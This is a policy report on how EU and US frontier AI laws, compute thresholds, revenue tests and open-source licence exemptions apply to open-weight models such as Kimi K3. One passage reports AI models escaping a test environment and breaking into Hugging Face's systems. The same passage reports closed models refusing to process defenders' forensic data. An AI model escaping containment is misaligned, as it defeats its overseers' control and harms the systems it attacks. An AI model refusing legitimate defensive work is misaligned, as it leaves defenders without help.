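# Open-weight AI models under frontier AI rules: who must comply, who can, and what exclusion from public contracts would mean

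## What open-weight release is and which rules apply to it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its developer may keep the training data and code private, but anyone who has the parameters can run the model on their own machines without asking permission. In 2024 and 2025 the European Union, California and New York adopted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and in 2026 the US Congress took up its own bill. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to regulate a few large laboratories that keep their models on their own servers, but many of them also cover developers that give their models away, and some can apply to firms that modify someone else's model.

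This mattered less while open models were far behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the model scored 57 on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the strongest closed model at the time.

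### Weights, and what publishing them changes

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights (or parameters), and produces a probability for each word or word fragment (a token) that could come next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little, over trillions of tokens of text, so that the predictions improve. The weights then hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in files. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in a repository of about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per weight. The files fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes a server full of AI chips.

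Anyone with the files can run the model privately, without sending prompts to a supplier that could refuse them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Hugging Face said publicly that it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the forensic data.

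A researcher with the files can also trace the model's internal activity or test it as often as the hardware allows, though the weights do not reveal what text the developer trained on. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples. Anyone can pass on copies of the original or altered model.

A licence sets the legal limits on these freedoms. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Moonshot's own licence for K3 requires attribution in large consumer products and a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that resell the model as a service. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that other licences restrict commercial use, cap volume or forbid using the outputs to train a competing model. Such terms can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open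 models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it. In practice, a licence restrains identifiable firms with legal departments, including nearly all that sell to governments, but does little to restrain anyone else.

The developer, for its part, gives up three powers for good:

- **Recall.** If a dangerous flaw turns up three months after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies or make anyone switch.
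- **Access control.** There is no account to suspend.
- **Monitoring.** Prompts do not pass through the developer's servers, so it learns of misuse only when somebody reports it.

Open-weight release also weakens built-in safeguards, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals at little cost. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally damaged a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage.

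How much danger all this adds is disputed. A 2023 Stanford brief led by Rishi Bommasani proposed counting only the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and a web search already make possible, and found limited evidence for it. Several generations of models have come out since then. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other firms urged Washington not to restrict open models prematurely, arguing partly that open weights give defenders the tools attackers already have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open weights widen access and competition but rejected the claim that they reliably favour defenders. He asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The companies on both sides have commercial interests in the matter. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Anthropic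 sells access to closed ones.

### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Anthropic's Claude Fable models are closed and hosted, so customers send prompts to an interface that Anthropic controls and never receive the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is open-weight. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is fully open, meaning its weights, architecture, code and training data are all public. With enough money, an outsider could train Olmo 3 again from scratch, or search its training data for a particular book, but nobody outside Moonshot can do either with K3.

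"Open source" is a less reliable label, because developers often apply it to releases that contain only weights. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI. It requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, but not always the data itself, so a model can meet it without being fully open. The label has legal consequences in Europe, where some of the AI Act's exemptions for open models depend on the licence.

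### From the developer to a government agency

An open-weight model can go through many steps between its publication and its use in a public office. For example, a benefits agency might end up using gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

OpenAI, the developer, knows the training data, the code and the results of its own tests. After it releases the weights, it can see download counts and public complaints, but it controls only what it publishes next.

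Hugging Face, the repository, can see the files and some information about who downloads them. It can take the page down or require a login, but copies already on other machines will remain there.

A small firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it on questions about benefits law. This downstream modifier has the weights and its own data but not OpenAI's data. It decides how the new version behaves, including whether it still refuses the requests the original refused.

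The modifier gives its version of the model to a cloud host. If the host offers the model as a managed service, prompts and answers pass through its machines, and it can log or filter them or cut off a customer, within the limits of the contract. If the host only rents out servers, it is much less involved with the model. Whoever operates the model is then responsible for access control, monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities, as Cooley points out, and may have no supplier who will indemnify it for harmful or infringing output.

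The integrator builds a product around the model, here an assistant for caseworkers. It writes the standing instructions, connects the agency's records and can swap the model for another. It learns about the model's origins from whatever documents the developer and the modifier chose to write.

The agency is last in the chain. It sees the assistant and its answers, but it may not know which weights the assistant runs on unless its contract requires the integrator to tell it. OpenAI, the only party that knows how the model was made, has no contract with the agency and may not know of it.

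The EU AI Act assigns roles along this route. The developer is the provider of the model and is responsible for it on the EU market. The integrator is a downstream provider, which builds the model into its own AI system, and the agency is a deployer, which uses that system in its work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives software resellers and platforms that sell other firms' AI products as examples of another role, the distributor. A repository that hosts only weights fits this role poorly, because the Act defines a distributor as a supplier of AI systems, and a file of weights is not yet a system. US frontier laws mainly regulate the frontier developer, which trained the model using compute above a set threshold. A host or integrator that trains nothing falls outside that definition.

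Public contracts sort the same firms differently:

- The **prime contractor** signs the contract with the public body and answers for the firms it brings in; here that is the integrator.
- A **subcontractor** does part of the work under an agreement with the prime contractor, as the cloud host might.
- A **flowdown** is a contract term that the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors.
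- **Debarment** is a formal decision that bars a named firm from public contracts for a period.

OpenAI is neither prime contractor nor subcontractor in this example, because it only published a file. Flowdown clauses pass obligations from one contract to the next, and OpenAI is not a party to any of these contracts. If the agency wants assurances about how the model was trained, the integrator has to find them in public documents or persuade the developer, which has no obligation to help, to provide them. A contract term that no one offering a given model can meet also excludes that model from public business as effectively as debarment would.

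### Training compute

Most frontier rules decide whom they cover at least partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how to change the weights takes about four more.

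Meta published both of the numbers needed for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of 2024: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk and below the 10^26 that US statutes generally use.

Many open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any given token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU figure. Using the total by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, far above the EU figure. A total parameter count, such as K3's 2.8 trillion, is therefore not enough to estimate training compute without the active share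 and the number of training tokens.

### The rules and their status

| Rule | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | EU regulation | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
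| Illinois SB 315 | State measure | Passed by June 2026; enactment unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Introduced 23 July 2026; no House floor vote by 17 September |
| White House model review | Voluntary programme | Order signed 2 June 2026; no duty to take part |

An amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to ComplexDiscovery. The only relevant grace period is for models already on the EU market before August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

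In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. That practice is mainly that of the large laboratories, so a duty that is routine for them may be new work for a small open-weight developer.

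Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois shortly before the federal proposals of June. A bill passed by the Illinois legislature still goes to the governor, and it becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it within 60 days of receiving it. Before treating the bill, SB 315, as binding, a developer can check whether it has a public act number.

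The FRONTIER Act could change all three state rows. Its sponsors, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, want one national standard on catastrophic risk in place of differing state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their initial June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. They narrowed the override during seven weeks of consultation, according to a summary on Capitol Releases. The bill would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk), submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that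 coverage also depends on substantial spending on AI research and development, which would spare many small firms.

None of this is law. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A month later, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models during testing (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September.

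The White House review rests on Executive Order 14409. The order directs federal agencies to build a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before release. It expressly creates no power to license models or require their approval. According to press reports that Cooley cites, the review guidelines do not apply to open-weight models. If so, the programme excludes the releases for which early access matters most, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model after launch but can fix an open-weight model only before publishing it.

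## Checking whether a developer is covered

To find out which of these rules apply to it, a developer needs to know the compute used to train its largest model, its revenue, its spending on AI, and the revenue and spending of companies under the same control. Compute is the first figure to check, because a developer whose models are all below every compute threshold usually doesn't need the others. In the EU, a developer's revenue and spending do not affect whether it is covered.

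### Training compute

The EU has the lowest compute threshold, at 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission treats a model above it as a general-purpose AI model if the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, developers typically use about this much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the usual formula, that dataset would contain roughly 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative, so a narrow model above it can fall outside the rules and a versatile model below it can fall inside. Courts may read the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on this reading. Offering the weights for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, wherever the developer is based.

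The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is weaker than the compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models end once the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, those duties apply from when the model reached the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

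The American rules start ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. CSIS traces the US approach to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all use this threshold. Illinois has enacted SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's governor signed the final text of RAISE on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026).

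Under California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the total includes compute from the first training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and other material modifications the developer makes. New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), the bill that rewrote RAISE, has the same rule. The formula based on parameters and tokens can therefore give too low a figure for a model with a long reinforcement-learning phase, because the model generates many attempts at each task and learns from only some of them.

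Both state laws also apply to a developer that has started training a model and intends to pass 10^26 operations, even if it hasn't yet done so, so it makes sense to calculate the planned total before renting chips.

Few developers are above the American threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number of models above it at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm notes that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That includes practically every open-weight developer who publishes without geographic limits. New York exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, the Empire AI research computing consortium, and an institute defined in the same provision of state law. These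 exemptions make little difference while academic models remain so far below 10^26.

### Revenue, spending and affiliates

The financial tests determine how much a developer above 10^26 has to do. In the three states, it becomes a large frontier developer if its annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million. California and New York use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a firm that passes $500 million in March becomes large the following January. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

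According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models, meaning smaller models that learn from a larger model's outputs. The final version dropped both criteria.

The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending to determine which developers it covers. Under the bill text on LegiScan, each is totaled over the preceding 36 months and recalculated on the first day of every month. A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to fall into either of the two upper tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

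Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a June 2026 proposal to legislators, uses the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP but adds a financial test that a developer can meet through either revenue or research spending.

| Rule and tier | Training compute | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP | None | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
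| EU: systemic-risk model | Over 10^25 | None | Also notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue | Also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
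| FRONTIER Act (bill): frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Transparency report, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also a safety framework, yearly outside audit, federal registration |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |
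| Anthropic (proposal) | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Risk testing, outside evaluation, safety framework, risk reports |

The federal bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over 36 months averages about $17 million a year, which a moderately successful startup can earn. Its spending threshold is much harder to reach, at an average of $333 million a year. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and heavy investment could therefore be a large frontier developer under the federal bill while staying far below the $500 million in revenue that California requires. A profitable company with a small AI division could meet California's revenue threshold but not the federal spending threshold.

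Spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Payments count whether the company books them as expenses or investments, so buying servers for training counts too. The price of the final training run is a poor guide to the total, since a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff. The developer has the invoices, but outsiders can rarely check the total. When Epoch AI compared research compute spending with final training runs at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to use accounts that did not cover all of 2025 and make several assumptions to convert FLOP into dollars.

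The FRONTIER Act also covers some companies that an earlier proposal left out. A House discussion draft from June counted a company as a frontier developer only if its yearly revenue exceeded $50 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company above 10^26 with no revenue must still publish a transparency report and report incidents.

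The last step is to count affiliates, which can change the result. In California and New York, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A small AI subsidiary of a large retailer therefore has to count the retailer's sales as well as its own. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. That seems right if the investor controls the developer, but doubtful if it only has a large minority stake and no special rights. SB 53 does not specify how much influence amounts to control, so a startup with one dominant backer would benefit from advice on its shareholder agreement.

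The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a parent company that owns the developer directly is not an affiliate. This is probably a drafting mistake, since direct ownership is the most obvious case, but it matters for any developer whose parent has most of the revenue.

### Five developers

The five cases below use published figures, and assumptions where developers have published none. None of the five clearly reaches 10^26, so for most open-weight developers today the practical question is how EU rules apply to them.

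| Developer | Training compute | EU | State laws and FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab, 7 billion parameters | About 8 × 10^22 FLOP | Just below the general-purpose line | Outside | Outside |
| Startup, 70 billion parameters | About 6 × 10^24 | General-purpose model | Outside | Outside |
| European firm, 41 billion active parameters | Perhaps 4 × 10^24 to above 10^25 | General-purpose, possibly systemic-risk | Very probably outside | Depends on compute and money |
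| Well-funded US firm | About 4 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk model | Outside | Over on compute, probably under on money |
| Chinese laboratory (Moonshot, Kimi K3) | Around 10^25 or more | Probably systemic-risk | Probably outside | Depends on research spending |

**The university lab** trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Another 400 billion tokens would take it over the EU's first threshold. Some academic projects are much larger. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That required about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts Apertus well inside the EU's general-purpose category.

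**The startup** reaches the same figure if it trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and the model uses every parameter for each token. It would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, which it could reach if it had enough money for a longer run. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation counts only the parameters active for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens in four stages. Its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the startup's, although the model has more parameters.

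**Mistral**, the French developer, is harder to classify. It released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, but did not publish the number of training tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens would have used 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 would have required about 41 trillion tokens. Both amounts are plausible for a large developer, so only Mistral, which knows how many tokens it used, can tell whether the model falls under the EU's heavier duties. Reaching the American threshold would have required more than 400 trillion tokens.

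**The US firm** is a hypothetical startup that trains a model with as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose it has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $30 million in revenue. Its model counts as a systemic-risk model in Europe, but the firm has no duties under the American frontier laws. If it then trains a successor with three times the compute, it passes 10^26 FLOP and becomes a frontier developer. It would still be in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act because its revenue is below $50 million, even though it has spent twice what the next tier requires. Once its 36-month revenue passes $50 million, it has 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, unless the bill's first-year transition is still running.

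Anthropic's proposal would probably not cover this firm either, since $2 billion over three years averages less than $1 billion a year. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the proposed threshold. But WIRED argued that a handful of promising startups could, because a competitive model now costs billions. Both views could be right in different years, since a startup that averages less than the limit could still exceed it in the year of its largest training run.

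**The Chinese laboratory** is Moonshot. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its earlier model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. If Moonshot reused K2's amount of text, pretraining alone took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's upper threshold, and reinforcement learning added to that. Any moderate increase in text would put K3 over. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP through pretraining would take about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2. K3 is therefore unlikely to be a frontier model under American law, though the amount of reinforcement learning leaves some doubt.

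CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by April 2026. If Moonshot trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be only an ordinary frontier developer in California unless its revenue grew fivefold or an affiliate's revenue made up the difference.

### Kimi K3 and cheap but capable models

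Lawmakers chose compute and revenue because they assumed that the most dangerous models would be the most expensive and come from the richest companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 casts doubt on both parts of that assumption. Moonshot unveiled it on 16 July 2026, when Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described a shrinking gap between Chinese and American models. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

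K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking fourth of 580 models. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists Claude Opus 4.8, a hosted model from a leading American laboratory, just below it at 55.7. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. If K3's compute stayed below 10^26, as the token arithmetic suggests, the American threshold leaves out one of the four highest-scoring models of that month.

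The laws are concerned with help in making weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a high score on a general index does not establish that a model poses these dangers. A model can be good at ordinary programming without being much use to someone trying to grow a pathogen. The evidence is somewhat more worrying for cyberattacks. Moonshot reported that K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark tests work on a computer's command line, which requires many of the skills an attacker needs. K3 therefore shows that compute has become a poor guide to general capability and gives some reason to expect the same for cyber capability, but it is much weaker evidence about biology.

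Training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's capability over time, partly because training methods improve. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. If this means that the new methods reach the same performance with 2.5 times less compute, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train with K2's methods would take 4 × 10^25 with K3's. One year of improvement at one company would then have moved an equally capable model from the American threshold to well below it.

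Revenue is an even weaker guide for open-weight developers. People who download K3 and run it themselves may pay Moonshot nothing, so a model can be widely used while its developer earns little. A competitor that hosts its model earns money from each customer and reaches $500 million in revenue much sooner with the same amount of use.

The revenue test also helps avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, an aim the California Legislature stated in SB 53's findings, since a company with little income has less money for compliance staff. But K3 came from a company that was small by the law's measure and not far behind the frontier. The Legislature foresaw this and warned in another finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

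### Compute or capability

A law could instead cover any model with dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network without human guidance, whatever the model cost to train. Developers could not avoid such a test by training more efficiently, and expensive but harmless models would no longer be covered. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by capability and would give the federal government mandatory access to them for testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

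The main objection is that a developer can only measure capability during or after training. It can estimate compute from its training plan months before the model exists, and hire the people it needs if the estimate is above the threshold. The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try, because a model that fails a task with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little fine-tuning. An open-weight developer has to consider all of these, since its users will have the weights and can keep trying for years.

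There is also no agreed capability test yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that the proposal gave much more detail on overriding state law than on the measurement methods and threshold definitions the system would depend on. A vague capability threshold could be worse for small developers than a crude compute threshold. A university lab can work out with one multiplication that SB 53 does not cover it, but under a capability rule it might have to pay for biological and cyber evaluations to learn that it had no further duties.

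Rules can also use compute and capability in sequence. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, and would let the government block a release if the tests reveal unacceptable risk. This seems the most practical arrangement, provided the threshold is low enough to include efficient models. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 is probably low enough to include K3. But K3 might still be exempt under Anthropic's financial test, because Moonshot's reported revenue was far below $500 million. Coverage would then depend on whether the company spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

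The EU has a version of this arrangement without a financial test. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption that a provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate capable models that fall below it. This handles efficient models better than the American statutes do, at least on paper. For open-weight models, however, designation after publication may come too late, because the provider can no longer recall the model.

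The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technical developments require it. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53 every year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), but only the legislature can enact them.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. There is a reasonable case for allowing increases, because if 200 models pass 10^26 operations by 2030, many may be ordinary, and a fixed threshold would burden developers who pose little risk. The ban on decreases would also stop the agency from lowering the thresholds to cover more developers.

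But the bill directs the Under Secretary to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to take gains in efficiency into account. Those gains let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which calls for a lower threshold. If a future open-weight model built with 5 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the Act, and Congress would have to amend the Act. The states probably could not act either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

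## Using the exemptions for open models

Articles 53 and 54 of the EU's AI Act exempt developers of general-purpose models from some paperwork if they meet four conditions. The developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, make no money from access to it, and publish certain information with the weights, and the model must not fall in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets these conditions in its July guidelines. A developer that fails any condition must produce the same documents as the maker of a closed model, even if anyone can download the weights.

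### What the exemption removes

| Duty under the AI Act | Exempt open model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
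| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification and safety duties | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation is a file on the model's architecture, training, testing, computing resources and energy use. The developer keeps it up to date and provides it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second set of documents explains to downstream firms what the model can do and how to build it into a product. The representative is a person or company in the EU who deals with the authorities for a developer based outside the EU.

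The two copyright duties remain because open weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. EU law generally allows companies to mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. A developer's copyright policy must include a way to find and obey these opt-outs. A small lab that trained on someone else's web crawl may find this harder than describing its model's architecture.

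The exemption saves less work than it appears to from the table, because an exempt developer still has to publish usage information that includes much of what is in the documents for downstream firms. The developer mainly avoids having to prepare the file on training and testing and, if it is outside the EU, having to appoint a representative.

The exemption rests on transparency. According to the AI Act's recitals, a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already shown the public much of what the required documents would contain. Systemic-risk models lose the exemption because nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer tested the model for help with cyberattacks, or what it did about the results. The developer loses the whole exemption, including parts that have little to do with safety, such as the waiver of the duty to appoint a representative.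 A startup that expects its next model to cross 10^25 FLOP would therefore do well to keep the training file anyway, because it is difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Access must be free of charge. The developer may verify users' identities for security, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It may also require credit and require recipients to redistribute the model under the same or comparable terms. If it does not require such terms, recipients must be free to sell a modified version under a closed licence of their own.

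The European Commission's guidelines list four kinds of terms that disqualify a licence: restrictions to research or non-commercial use only, bans on redistribution, requirements for an extra licence above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms, but a later one allows specific safety terms if they address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, are proportionate, and do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on building weapons would probably pass, but a ban on training competing models probably would not, since it protects the developer's business.

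The developer also may not monetise the model, and the Commission counts more than a price tag as monetisation:

- charging for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale, while academic use is free
- making users buy support, training or maintenance to get the model or keep it working
- offering the model only on the developer's own platform, behind a payment or beside paid advertising
- collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain

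Developers may still sell optional support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features, as long as the free model remains usable without them. The Commission also ignores payments between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage in enough detail for others to run and change the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it. The EU does not require the developer to publish the training data or code, so an open-weight model can qualify without being fully open.

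### Three licences

Apache 2.0 easily meets the licence condition. It grants all four rights and requires users to do little more than keep the legal notices and mark the files they change. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under this licence, and the company's stronger paid models do not disqualify it, because the Commission accepts paid premium versions. The other conditions still apply, so a lab that uploads weights under Apache 2.0 with a two-line description does not qualify, because it has not published enough about usage.

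Community licences usually don't qualify for the exemption. Meta's Llama 3 licence lets most companies use the models for free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models must ask Meta for a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, but the Commission rules out user thresholds of this kind. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was trained with roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so it loses the exemption only because of its licence.

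Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Its attribution clause is acceptable, but the separate agreement it requires from high-revenue resellers is a commercial licence for a specific use. Even if Moonshot convinced the Commission that K3 poses no systemic risk, it would still need to write both sets of documents and appoint a representative in the EU. Moonshot could remove the reseller requirement, but large cloud companies could then sell K3 without paying.

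A research-only licence does not qualify for the exemptions because it restricts how the model can be used, and a developer that sells commercial licences alongside it also fails because it is monetising the model. A university that chooses a research-only licence to limit misuse could therefore face more paperwork than if it had used Apache 2.0. The AI Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it is doubtful that this covers weights anyone can download from a public repository. A university that trains a model with more than 10^23 FLOP should get advice before relying on this exclusion.

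Providers that make mistakes risk a Commission fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The maximum is therefore €15 million for every company with a turnover below €500 million, which gives a small developer good reason to use a standard licence without editing it.

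### Where to draw the line

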